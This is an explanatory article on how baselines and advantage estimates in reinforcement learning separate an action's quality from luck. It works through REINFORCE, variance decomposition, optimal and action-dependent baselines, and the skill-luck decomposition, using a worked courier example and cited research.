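# How baselines and advantage estimates separate action quality from luck in reinforcement learning

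## Why a good outcome does not show a good decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, large language models. The agent sees only the outcome that followed its action, and does not see how likely that outcome was. Where chance plays a part, a poor action can earn a high reward and a sound one can earn nothing. Baselines, advantage functions and related techniques try to correct for this by comparing an action's result with the result the agent could have expected in that situation.

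Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, illustrate the difficulty with a lottery. Two people each buy a ticket and choose their favourite numbers, and one of them wins a million dollars. The winner's choice did lead to the money, because other numbers would have won nothing. But in a fair lottery both choices had the same expected payoff, so the winner's choice was no better than the loser's. A learner who went by the result alone would wrongly conclude that it was. The role of luck is easy to see in a lottery, but Pan and Schölkopf point out that separating luck from skill becomes much harder when many actions precede a delayed reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

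People who study human decisions have also long distinguished the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote "A decision is therefore a bet" and held that it should be judged by the stakes and the odds. They then tested whether laypeople judge decisions that way by asking twenty undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician chose to perform a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success, even though the students knew the odds each time and the outcome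 added no information about the quality of the decision. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a pre-registered replication with 692 online participants, found the bias again.

Outcomes can still be evidence about a decision, and Baron and Hershey do not claim otherwise. An outcome can hint at something the decision maker knew and the judge did not, and the outcomes of many similar decisions can be used to estimate the odds. Someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up learns something about the share of red cards with every draw, while someone who knows the deck is an ordinary one learns nothing. A reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't know the probabilities, so it can't ignore the result and judge by them, as the students should have done. It has to estimate them by averaging outcomes, and most of what follows concerns how to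 make that averaging less wasteful.

### States, returns and values

At each step the agent is in a state s, which comprises whatever about the present situation it can use in choosing. It picks an action a by its policy π, usually a random rule: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The environment then produces a reward r and a new state, often with some randomness of its own. The return G is the total reward that actually followed a decision. For a decision at step t,

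Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a γ below 1 keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away.

The return is a record of one run. Two other quantities are averages over all the runs that could have happened:

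V(s) = the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy

Q(s, a) = the expected return from state s if the agent takes action a and then follows its policy

The state value V is the average of the action values Q, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Whether an action was good depends on how its Q compares with the Q of the other actions available in the same state. The difference Q − V is called the advantage. In the lottery, every ticket has the same Q, and only the return G differs.

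Judging a decision by its Q-value is not the only approach. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, considers how to assess decision makers, including language models, and argues that a score built from realised outcomes "measures the wrong thing", since the outcome depends on how the uncertainty happens to resolve. That agrees with the argument above, but Helzner's remedy is to check whether an agent's choices cohere with one another as expected-utility reasoning requires, whereas Q depends on the environment's actual probabilities. An agent that reasons impeccably from bad information can still choose the action with the lower Q, which counts as a mistake in reinforcement learning. Helzner allows that outcomes can stand in for decision quality under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn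 the objective probabilities. An agent that can face the same choice thousands of times in a simulator comes fairly close to having that information, unlike an agent that faces it only once.

Q also depends on what the agent does afterwards. A chess move that sets up a strong combination has a low Q for a player who will not find it.

### A courier with two routes

In an invented example, a courier sees each morning whether the day is easy or hard, which are equally likely. The courier then takes the safe route or the risky one, each half the time. Because there is only one decision a day, the return is that day's pay, with no discounting.

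| Day | Route | Pay | Q | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Safe | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Easy | Risky | 20 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hard | Safe | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard | Risky | 10 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | 4 | 3 |

On an easy day, the risky route yields 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average and the safe route always yields 10, so a courier who chooses each route half the time averages 9. On a hard day, the risky route averages 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the safe route always yields 2, so the same courier averages 3. The average over all days is 6.

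So the risky route is the wrong choice on an easy day and the right one on a hard day. The largest possible return, 20, comes only from making the wrong choice on an easy day and getting lucky. The correct choice on an easy day has a guaranteed return of 10, so ranking the courier's decisions by return would put a mistake first. A return of 0 can follow either that same mistake or the right choice on a hard day.

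### REINFORCE

The simplest method of learning from returns does something close to that ranking, though it is correct on average. Williams (1992) introduced it as REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The agent acts, waits for the return, and then increases the probability of the actions it took, using an update proportional to that return.

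The justification takes a few lines, which *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) sets out in the form now usual. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable parameters, and let a trajectory τ be the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The goal is to increase the expected return J:

J = Σ P(τ) G(τ), summed over all trajectories

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting state's probability, the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

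P(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

To improve the policy, the agent needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Differentiating the sum directly is no use, because the agent can't list all trajectories and does not know the environment's probabilities. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇P = P ∇log P, and so

∇J = Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ) G(τ) = E[ G(τ) ∇log P(τ) ]

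This is an average over trajectories, which the agent can estimate by acting and recording what happens. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain θ. The environment's terms drop out:

∇J = E[ G(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Moving θ in the direction of ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes the action taken at step t more probable. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a recent textbook, also describes the formula as log-probability gradients weighted by the trajectory's return. An action cannot change the rewards that came before it, and the products of its gradient with those earlier rewards average to zero, so a standard refinement (with γ = 1) is to replace G(τ) at each step with Gₜ, the return from that step on.

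Williams proved that when all parameters share a learning rate, the average REINFORCE update points exactly along the gradient of expected reward. His rule also allows for first subtracting a baseline from the reward, which we set to zero for now. A single update can still be badly off. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes the high variance of plain REINFORCE to its use of sampled returns to estimate Q.

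The courier shows how badly. Suppose one parameter θ controls the probability p of taking the risky route on easy days, through the usual logistic curve, and that p is now 0.5. For a unit of this kind, Williams works out that ∇log π equals 1 − p after the risky choice and −p after the safe one. Before any learning rate, then, an easy day produces one of these updates to θ, where a positive number makes the risky route more likely:

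- A risky win, one easy day in five: 20 × 0.5 = +10.
- A risky loss, three in ten: 0 × 0.5 = 0.
- A safe delivery, one in two: 10 × (−0.5) = −5.

The average update is 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5. This is the correct gradient, and it points away from the risky route. But the courier's largest single update is toward the risky route, and it is twice as large as any update away from it. The updates have a standard deviation of about 5.7, so it takes roughly 500 easy days before their average lies two standard errors from zero.

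When the courier takes the worse route and loses, the reward is zero, so the update is zero too. Williams notes that his rule, in its simplest two-action form with rewards of 0 and 1, coincides with an older scheme called linear reward-inaction, named for making no change when there is no reward. Without negative rewards, plain REINFORCE never pushes an action down for failing. It only pushes actions up by different amounts, and relies on the better ones being pushed up more in the long run.

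### Where the variation in a return comes from

Williams lists the places where randomness can enter a reward: the situation the environment presents, the choice the learner makes in it, and the reward the environment gives for that choice in that situation. For the courier one can put a figure on each. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 40 for the courier's daily pay, and it divides exactly:

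| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The situation (easy or hard day) | 9 | 22.5% |
| The decision (safe or risky) | 1 | 2.5% |
| Chance after the decision | 30 | 75% |

Only one part bears on whether the courier chose well, and it is by far the smallest. The numbers in this toy example are meant to be simple, not typical, so real tasks may not split this way.

Most tasks involve more than one decision, so the agent's own later choices also add to the variation in the return. If the courier had a second parcel to deliver in the afternoon, the return that follows the morning's choice would include the afternoon's pay, and so would vary with the afternoon's route. In Williams's version for multi-step tasks, a single reward arrives at the end of the episode and multiplies the update for every step in it, so a sound choice in the morning is updated with the same reward as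 a blunder in the afternoon. Pan and Schölkopf divide the randomness of a return between the agent's policy and the environment, which attributes later choices to the policy, but for judging the morning's decision those choices are as much noise as the traffic is.

Published estimates of how much luck a return contains depend on what one averages first. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a 2-billion-parameter language model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office, where each eligible call to a software tool had a 25% chance of a fault. Sakib defines the "luck share" as the fraction of the variance in reward, on a fixed task, that the environment's random draws explain after averaging over the model's own choices. To estimate it, Sakib ran each of 16 test tasks under eight different fault schedules, with eight attempts per schedule, and compared the variation between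 schedules with the variation within them. Sakib notes that the remaining variance includes the interaction between the random draws and the model's choices, since the same fault can ruin one attempt and leave another unharmed, so it does not measure skill alone.

On the courier's easy day, the share of variance due to luck depends on whether we take the route as known. Suppose traffic on the risky route is already either clear or jammed when the courier sets out. Averaged over both routes, the pay is 15 on a clear day and 5 on a jammed one. This difference accounts for 24 of the total variance of 49, a luck share of 0.49. If we take the route as known, however, chance accounts for 48 of the 49. Both figures are correct, but the second is the relevant one for judging what a result reveals about a decision already made.

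## Subtracting a baseline

Before choosing a route, the courier can expect 9 on an easy day and 3 on a hard one. The choice of route deserves no credit for that difference, so it makes sense to take the expected amount off the return before using the return to grade the choice. A baseline is a number b that the agent subtracts in this way:

update = (Gₜ − b) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The use of baselines predates REINFORCE. Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis described reinforcement comparison, in which a learner compares each reward with a running average of earlier rewards. Williams's result about the average update holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action taken.

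### Why the average update stays the same

In a given state, the baseline's contribution to the average update is b(s) times the average of ∇log π. Since ∇log π = ∇π / π, the probabilities cancel:

E[ b(s) ∇log π(a | s) ] = b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever θ is, so a change in θ that makes one action more likely must take the same amount of probability from the others. If b is the same for every action, these gains and losses cancel when multiplied by b, so subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This is true even if b is a poor guess, although a poor guess can make single updates much noisier.

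With V = 9 as the baseline, and the courier again choosing each route half the time, an easy day produces these updates:

- A risky win, one easy day in five: (20 − 9) × 0.5 = +5.5.
- A risky loss, three in ten: (0 − 9) × 0.5 = −4.5.
- A safe delivery, one in two: (10 − 9) × (−0.5) = −0.5.

The average is 0.2 × 5.5 − 0.3 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5, the same as before. But a loss on the risky route now makes that route less likely, which never happened under plain REINFORCE. The standard deviation of the updates falls from about 5.7 to about 3.5, so the courier needs roughly 190 easy days instead of 500 before the average is two standard errors from zero.

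The proof fails if b depends on the action, because b(s, a) can't be moved outside the sum. The remaining term, Σₐ b(s, a) ∇π(a | s), is usually not zero. Suppose the courier subtracts each route's own Q, 8 for the risky route and 10 for the safe one. The updates become +6 for a risky win, −4 for a risky loss and 0 for a safe delivery, and their average is 0.2 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 0. The courier would never learn which route is better, because the subtraction has removed the difference between the routes' average returns.

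The repair is to add the missing term back. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, give the corrected update as

(G − b(s, a)) ∇log π(a | s) + ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) b(s, a)

where the gradient in the second term acts only on π. For the courier this term is −0.5, which restores the correct average. It needs no new experience of the environment, since it involves only the policy and the baseline, and the agent can evaluate both as often as it likes.

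A baseline may use more than the current state. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, allow it to depend on any earlier states, actions and rewards, all of which are fixed before the agent acts. For language models, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, state that the baseline must be independent of the sampled response. A group baseline meets this condition if it leaves out the response being scored. Information from after the action is riskier because the action may have influenced it.

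An agent can also violate the condition less obviously, by fitting its baseline to a batch of returns and then subtracting the baseline from those same returns. The baseline then depends on the actions, because the actions affected the returns it was fitted to. Tucker and colleagues point out that a flexible enough neural network could memorise every return in the batch, which would leave a learning signal of zero.

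### The baseline with the least variance

Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity, they subtract a multiple of a correlated quantity whose average they already know. Here the correlated quantity is ∇log π, whose average is zero, and the multiple is b.

One can then ask which b gives the least variance. Let w be the squared length of the vector ∇log π(a | s), and count the variance of an update as the sum of the variances of its components. The average update does not depend on b, so minimising the variance means minimising the average squared length:

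E[(G − b)² w] = E[G² w] − 2b E[G w] + b² E[w]

This is a parabola in b. Setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

b* = E[G w] / E[w]

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, include this derivation and cite Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) and Peters and Schaal (2008) for the formula. The best baseline is an average return, but a weighted one, in which actions with a longer ∇log π count for more. Any other baseline adds (b − b*)² E[w] to the variance. Chung and colleagues also work out how far the state value lies from the optimum:

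V = b* − Cov(G, w) / E[w]

So V is the best baseline whenever the return and w are uncorrelated. That is the case for the courier at p = 0.5, where ∇log π is equally long for both routes. Later in training, b* and V differ. Suppose the courier now takes the risky route on only one easy day in ten. The rarer route then has the longer ∇log π, so b* = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2, while V, with the weights swapped, is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Even so, the variance of the update is 7.78 with b*, 8.01 with V and 13.83 with no baseline, so V achieves about 96% of the possible reduction.

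Keane and Gao reach a similar conclusion in a more general setting. The formula above treats one decision at a time, while their optimal baseline accounts for the fact that updates from different steps of a run add up and can be correlated. They find that V usually reduces variance about as well as the optimal baseline, though they also show that the optimal baseline can be better by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, if two actions always give rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal baseline makes both possible updates identical and so leaves no variance, while V leaves some unless the actions are equally likely. Whenever V leaves any variance in this example, the factor is infinite, but the variance itself may be small.

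In practice, almost everyone uses V as the baseline. Zeng and colleagues explain that w takes a lot of computation to calculate for each sample, and that if w is ignored, V is the baseline closest to the returns in mean squared error.

The baseline does not have to be accurate either, because the variance reduction lost to an error grows with the square of the error. *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where V is known exactly. A small language model, the student, generates text, and each token (a word or piece of a word) earns a reward equal to its log-probability under a larger teacher model minus its log-probability under the student. The expected reward is then minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the computer can calculate it from numbers it already has. Subtracting this expected reward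 raised average accuracy by up to 3.6 percentage points over the same training without a baseline. By the paper's approximation, a baseline that is off by 10% keeps about 99% of the variance reduction, and a rough version computed from the student's five most likely tokens performed about as well as the exact one. The same rule applies to the courier. A constant baseline of 6, the average over all days, is a third too low on an easy day, yet at p = 0.5 it still achieves 89% of the reduction that V does.

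### What is left after subtracting V

The earlier split of the courier's variance of 40 into 9 for the situation, 1 for the decision and 30 for chance follows from the law of total variance:

Var(G) = Var[ V(s) ] + E[ Var(Q(s, a) | s) ] + E[ Var(G | s, a) ]

The 9 is 3 squared, because V is always 3 away from the overall mean, and the 1 is 1 squared, because each route's Q is always 1 away from V. The 30 is the average variance of the pay over the four equally likely combinations of day and route: 96 for the risky route on an easy day, 24 for the risky route on a hard day, and 0 for the safe route on either day.

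Subtracting V(s) removes only the contribution of the situation, so the variance of the score G − V is still 31 even with a perfect state baseline. The table compares the score for each outcome with the route's advantage, Q − V.

| Outcome | Share of days | G − V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy day, safe | 25% | +1 | +1 |
| Easy day, risky, win | 10% | +11 | −1 |
| Easy day, risky, loss | 15% | −9 | −1 |
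| Hard day, safe | 25% | −1 | −1 |
| Hard day, risky, win | 10% | +7 | +1 |
| Hard day, risky, loss | 15% | −3 | +1 |

The score has the wrong sign on one day in four. The worst case is a lucky win on an easy day, which scores +11 even though the courier chose the inferior route. The state baseline corrects for the luck of getting an easy or hard day, so a safe delivery on an easy day no longer looks five times as good as one on a hard day just because easy days have higher rewards. But it contains no information about whether the traffic happened to be clear, so that luck still affects the score.

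The updates are less noisy than that may suggest, because a baseline also has a second effect. Without one, the average update on an easy day is +4 after the risky route and −5 after the safe route, so the update depends heavily on which route the courier happens to take. With V subtracted, the average update is −0.5 after either route. The variance of the update drops from 32.25 to 12, all of which comes from variation in the risky route's pay.

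In the training that Oh and colleagues study, the student's choice of token completely determines that token's reward. Because there is no luck within a step, a state baseline can remove more of the noise. In most tasks, as in the courier's, the reward also depends on chance after the action is chosen.

### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline that depends on both the state and the action might help more than one that depends on the state alone. Several research groups proposed such baselines in 2017 and 2018, using the correction term that keeps the average update right, and reported much lower variance and faster learning. Tucker and colleagues investigated these gains and disputed them.

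They split the variance of the update into three parts, much as the courier's pay splits above. One part comes from visiting only some of the states, one from trying only a single action in each state, and one from seeing only a single continuation after that action. The baseline affects only the part due to the action. A perfect action-dependent baseline reduces that part to zero, but it can't reduce the variance due to the continuation, which is the part due to luck. An action-dependent baseline can therefore improve on a state baseline only by removing the action variance that the state baseline leaves behind, and for the courier at p = 0.5 there is none left.

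Tucker and colleagues measured these parts of the variance on simulated robots that learn to walk or run, and on a simple task of steering a point mass, where they could calculate them almost exactly. On the point-mass task, the state baseline left the action's part much smaller than the continuation's part, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have made little difference. The same was true for a simulated humanoid when the score was the plain discounted return. With a less noisy estimate in place of the return, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped the humanoid. But the baselines in these methods are neural networks that have to learn from data, and the learned action-dependent baseline left about as much variance as the learned state baseline. Both left far more than the perfect versions.

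That raised the question of where the published gains had come from, so Tucker and colleagues read the code released with three of the papers:

- The program for Q-Prop rescaled the main part of the update but not the correction term, so the two no longer fitted together and the average update was biased. With the scaling fixed, Q-Prop did about as well on the humanoid and on a running robot as trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard method without an action-dependent baseline. The biased version beat both.
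- The paper on Stein control variates had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude. Tucker and colleagues traced this to a poorly trained estimate of V, and an ordinary state baseline achieved a comparable reduction. The program also fitted its baseline to the current batch before using it, which is the error described earlier. This biased version did best on the humanoid but was unstable on the running robot.
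- The program for a method named LAX had two serious faults in its robot experiments, and once Tucker and colleagues had corrected them, it showed no improvement over a state baseline.

Some of the performance gains were therefore real, but they came from accepting bias in exchange for lower variance. The papers had presented their methods as unbiased, and Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that they needed the published code to discover otherwise.

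Tucker and colleagues' measurements also suggested a simpler improvement. The simulated tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, so little reward remains to be earned near the end, but the usual networks for estimating V were not given the time left. They had the network predict an average reward per step, multiplied it by the discounted time remaining, and added a second output that depends on the state. Across the tasks they tried, this did better than TRPO with or without an action-dependent baseline. They caution that the balance could differ in tasks where one action has a large effect on the return, such as a step off a cliff.

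### Effects that variance does not explain

So far the case for baselines has rested on lower variance. Chung and colleagues found a way to test whether baselines affect learning only through variance. Because the variance is a parabola in b, two baselines at equal distances above and below b* give the same variance. If variance were all that mattered, an agent should learn equally well with either.

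They used a bandit, a problem with one state and a few actions, or arms, whose rewards were fixed at 1, 0.7 and 0. They trained the policy with the natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy gradient that here changes only the parameter of the arm it tried, by an amount proportional to

(reward − b) / π(arm)

Dividing by the arm's probability makes the step large when the arm was an unlikely choice. The policy started with about 88% of its probability on the worthless arm and under 1% on the best. All fifteen runs with the baseline 0.5 above b* ended on the best arm. With the baseline 0.5 below b*, the policy settled quickly on a single arm, which in some runs was the arm worth 0.7. Some runs with b* itself also ended on that arm. With V as the baseline, every run moved toward the best arm, though sometimes slowly.

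The difference comes from the sign of the update. If the baseline is low, reward − b is positive for most arms, so whichever arm the agent tries usually becomes more likely to be tried again, and each repeat reinforces it further. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most updates negative, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it has just done and keeps exploring. In a simpler bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, they set the baseline to −1, which makes the update positive even for the arm with reward 0. Between 5% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on that arm, and the share rose with the size of the learning step.

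The baseline with the least variance can therefore be the wrong one to use. Chung and colleagues prove that in the three-armed bandit, starting from equal probabilities, an agent that uses b* has a positive chance of choosing the 0.7 arm forever. The initial b* is about 0.57, below 0.7, so each pull of that arm reinforces it. A baseline anywhere between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best arm with certainty, despite its larger variance, because only pulls of the best arm are then reinforced. But to choose such a baseline, an agent would have to know roughly what rewards the two best arms give.

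A similar pattern appeared in a task with many steps, set in a grid of four rooms. The rooms next to the start had goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room had a goal worth 1. With a baseline 1 below b*, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. Agents with higher baselines earned more and kept their policies more varied, though they did not fully reach the best policy. Chung and colleagues used exact action values in this experiment and fixed rewards in the bandits, so luck after the action played no part. The agents that failed were unlucky in which actions they tried first.

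These failures depend partly on the natural gradient. For the two-armed bandit, Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient reaches the best arm if its step size shrinks at a suitable rate, although they saw it linger near the wrong arm when the baseline was negative. The natural gradient is also guaranteed to reach the best arm with any bounded baseline if the learner samples actions from a separate policy that keeps trying every arm often enough, and reweights the updates to account for the difference.

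In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) examine why V works so well as a baseline. Earlier work showed that the natural gradient without a baseline can permanently fail to reach the best policy, even in a bandit where all the rewards are positive and free of noise. Mei and colleagues prove that with the true V as the baseline, the natural gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Lower variance can't be the reason, because the variance grows without limit with or without the baseline. As the policy settles on one arm, the probabilities of the others approach zero, and the updates divide by those probabilities.

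Their explanation is that the baseline keeps the agent from committing to one arm too quickly. Without a baseline, each repeat of a mediocre arm raises its parameter by a similar amount, and the chance of trying anything else falls exponentially, which can be so fast that the agent never tries another arm again. With V subtracted, the steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain, because V approaches the reward of the dominant arm and the difference between them approaches zero. The chance of trying something else then falls no faster than 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the agent eventually tries every arm again.

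A policy can take a very long time to move to the best arm. In one simulation with 20 arms, Mei and colleagues started the policy with 88% of its probability on an arm with a mean reward of 0.95, when the best arm's mean was 0.97. The rewards were very noisy, with the best arm giving either −2.03 or 3.97. The policy eventually moved to the best arm after about eight million updates.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to larger systems. In their 2026 work on language models, Zeng and colleagues and Oh and colleagues still justify baselines as a way to reduce variance, and both train with ordinary policy gradients.

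In the bandit that Mei and colleagues analyze, no update lowers the expected reward when rewards are fixed and V is the baseline. When rewards are noisy, a good arm can give a low reward, and the update then makes the policy worse, as the courier's lucky win does. To guarantee progress on average, Mei and colleagues make the step size proportional to the arm's probability and to the size of its advantage, so the policy changes very little when the advantage is small compared with the noise. But an agent that is still learning does not know its advantages or the true V, and they leave open what happens when it has to estimate the baseline.

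## The advantage function and its estimation from one trajectory

Even with a perfect state baseline, the courier's lucky win on an easy day scores +11, although the risky route was the wrong choice. The score the courier needs is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q and V are both averages over everything that could happen next, so their difference, the advantage, does not depend on luck. But the agent never observes the advantage and has to estimate it from runs whose outcomes are partly luck. Estimation methods differ in how much that luck affects the estimate.

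Under the agent's own policy, the advantages in any state average to zero, because V is the policy's average of Q:

Σₐ π(a | s) A(s, a) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − V(s) = V(s) − V(s) = 0

For the courier on an easy day, with each route equally likely, the advantages are +1 for the safe route and −1 for the risky one. If the courier takes the risky route only one time in ten, V rises to 9.8 and the advantages become +0.2 and −1.8. Weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, they still average to zero. The safe route still yields 10, but its advantage is smaller because the courier now usually takes it.

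### Where the advantage comes from

The idea goes back to *Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993), where it was meant for controllers that act many times a second and had little to do with luck. For such controllers, one wrong action in a long sequence of good ones barely changes the total reward, so all the actions in a state have nearly the same Q, while Q differs greatly from one state to another. A learned approximation of Q always has some error, which can easily exceed the small differences that determine which action is best.

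Baird's test problem makes this concrete. The agent sets the speed u of a point at position x, and reward accumulates at the rate −x² − u², so the agent should bring the point back to zero without moving it too fast. With a short time step Δt and no discounting, the optimal action value is approximately

Q(x, u) ≈ −x² − Δt (x + u)²

The best action is u = −x, but only the second term depends on the action, and that term vanishes as Δt shrinks. Baird's method stores that term separately and divides it by Δt. This leaves −(x + u)², which is largest at the best action and doesn't depend on the time step. In simulations with long time steps and no noise, the method learned slightly faster than Q-learning, the standard method, which stores Q itself. With noise or short time steps, it was more than 100,000 times faster. Harmon, Baird and Klopf also found, in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential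 Game*, that Q-learning failed to converge as the time step became small, while advantage updating converged at every time step they tried.

Baird compared each action with the best one available, so in his version the largest advantage in a state is zero and all the others are negative. The version now usual in policy gradient methods, where the average advantage in a state is zero, appears in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000). The paper shows when a learned approximation can replace the true Q in the policy gradient without changing the gradient's direction. Under its conditions, the approximation must get the relative values of the actions right within each state, but it need not get their absolute level or the differences between states right.

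*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) interprets the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the expected return, compared with what would normally have happened in that state. In one of its examples, an agent moves along a chain of states and in each one chooses "up" for a reward of 1 or "down" for a reward of 0. Both actions lead to the same next state. The Q-value of going up includes the rewards of all later choices, so it changes whenever the policy changes at a later state. The advantage of going up is 1 − π(up | s), which depends only on the policy in the current state.

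That should make the advantage a steadier target for a learner whose policy keeps changing. Pan and colleagues checked this in a simplified version of the video game Breakout, using 3,072 pairs of states and actions, and found that advantages changed less than Q-values from one policy update to the next. They don't expect this to hold everywhere, because the advantage also depends on the later policy if each action leads into a separate branch of the future.

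### Starting point, skill and luck

The advantage also gives an exact account of why a particular return came out as it did. Take first a world without chance, where the state and action fix both the reward and the next state. Then Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), and so

Aₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Add up the discounted advantages along a run:

A₀ + γA₁ + … = [r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + …

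The γV(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γV(s₁) from the second, and the same happens to the value of every later state. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the rewards and the first value survive:

Σ γᵗAₜ = G − V(s₀)

In such a world, the return differs from its expected value only because of the agent's own choices.

When there is chance, r + γV(next state) no longer equals Q, and the gap between them is the luck term:

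Bₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

It follows that rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) = Aₜ + Bₜ. The left-hand side still telescopes, so

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ(Aₜ + Bₜ)

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), who derived this result, interpret the three parts as the average return, the agent's skill and its luck. They picture the environment as a second player, "nature", which moves after the agent by choosing the next state with fixed probabilities. B is then nature's advantage, or how much better nature's move was for the agent than nature's average move. For every state and action, B averages to zero. In their version, the state and action determine the reward, so luck enters only through the next state. The definition above also covers luck in the reward itself, which is needed for the courier's pay.

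To see these terms in a run with several decisions, suppose the courier makes three deliveries a day, with γ = 1. Conditions for each delivery are easy or hard with equal probability, whatever happened before, and the courier still takes each route half the time. Every delivery still to come is worth 6 on average. A day that starts with easy conditions therefore has V = 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. Here is one such day:

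| Delivery | Conditions | Route | Pay | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | Safe | 10 | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| 2 | Easy | Risky, loss | 0 | −1 | −11 | −12 |
| 3 | Hard | Risky, loss | 0 | +1 | −4 | −3 |

The first delivery has some good luck even though the safe route always pays 10, because the conditions for the next delivery turn out to be easy, and that is worth 3 more than average. The second has two pieces of bad luck. The courier could expect 8 from the risky route and gets nothing, and the conditions for the last delivery turn out to be hard, which costs another 3. The whole day adds up to

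21 + (1 − 1 + 1) + (3 − 11 − 4) = 10

which is the day's pay. The courier earned 11 less than expected despite a skill total of +1, because luck cost 12.

Over many such days, the variance of the total pay is 120. Each A and B averages to zero given everything before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. The conditions for the first delivery account for 9 of the 120, the courier's choices for 3 and luck for 108. Luck's share is 90%, compared with 75% when there was only one delivery. Part of the increase comes from counting the conditions at the second delivery as luck, because chance decides them after the first delivery, even though they are part of the situation once the courier gets there.

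Luck plays no part when a language model writes an answer with no outside input and the grading is free of chance. Each next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so B is zero at every step, and all the variation in the return for a given prompt comes from the model's choices of tokens. Events outside the model, such as the faults in Sakib's simulated back office, reintroduce luck.

### Comparing two policies

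The decomposition holds for any run, even if a different policy produced it. Let V, A and B belong to a policy π, and let another policy μ choose the actions. Now average over the runs that μ produces from a given start. The luck terms drop out, because once the state and action are given, the environment responds in the same way whoever chose the action. The average of G is the value of μ, so

Vᵘ(s₀) − Vᵖ(s₀) = average under μ of Σ γᵗAᵖ(sₜ, aₜ)

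where the superscripts u and p stand for μ and π. This is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved directly, by adding and subtracting state values along the run. It means that an agent's total gain from switching policies is the sum of the old policy's advantages, collected along the new policy's runs.

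For example, suppose the courier switches to always taking the better route, which is the safe one in easy conditions and the risky one in hard conditions. Each choice has an advantage of +1 under the old policy, so three deliveries a day raise the daily average by 3, from 18 to 21. A direct calculation gives the same total, since the better route yields 10 in easy conditions and an average of 4 in hard ones, or 7 per delivery on average.

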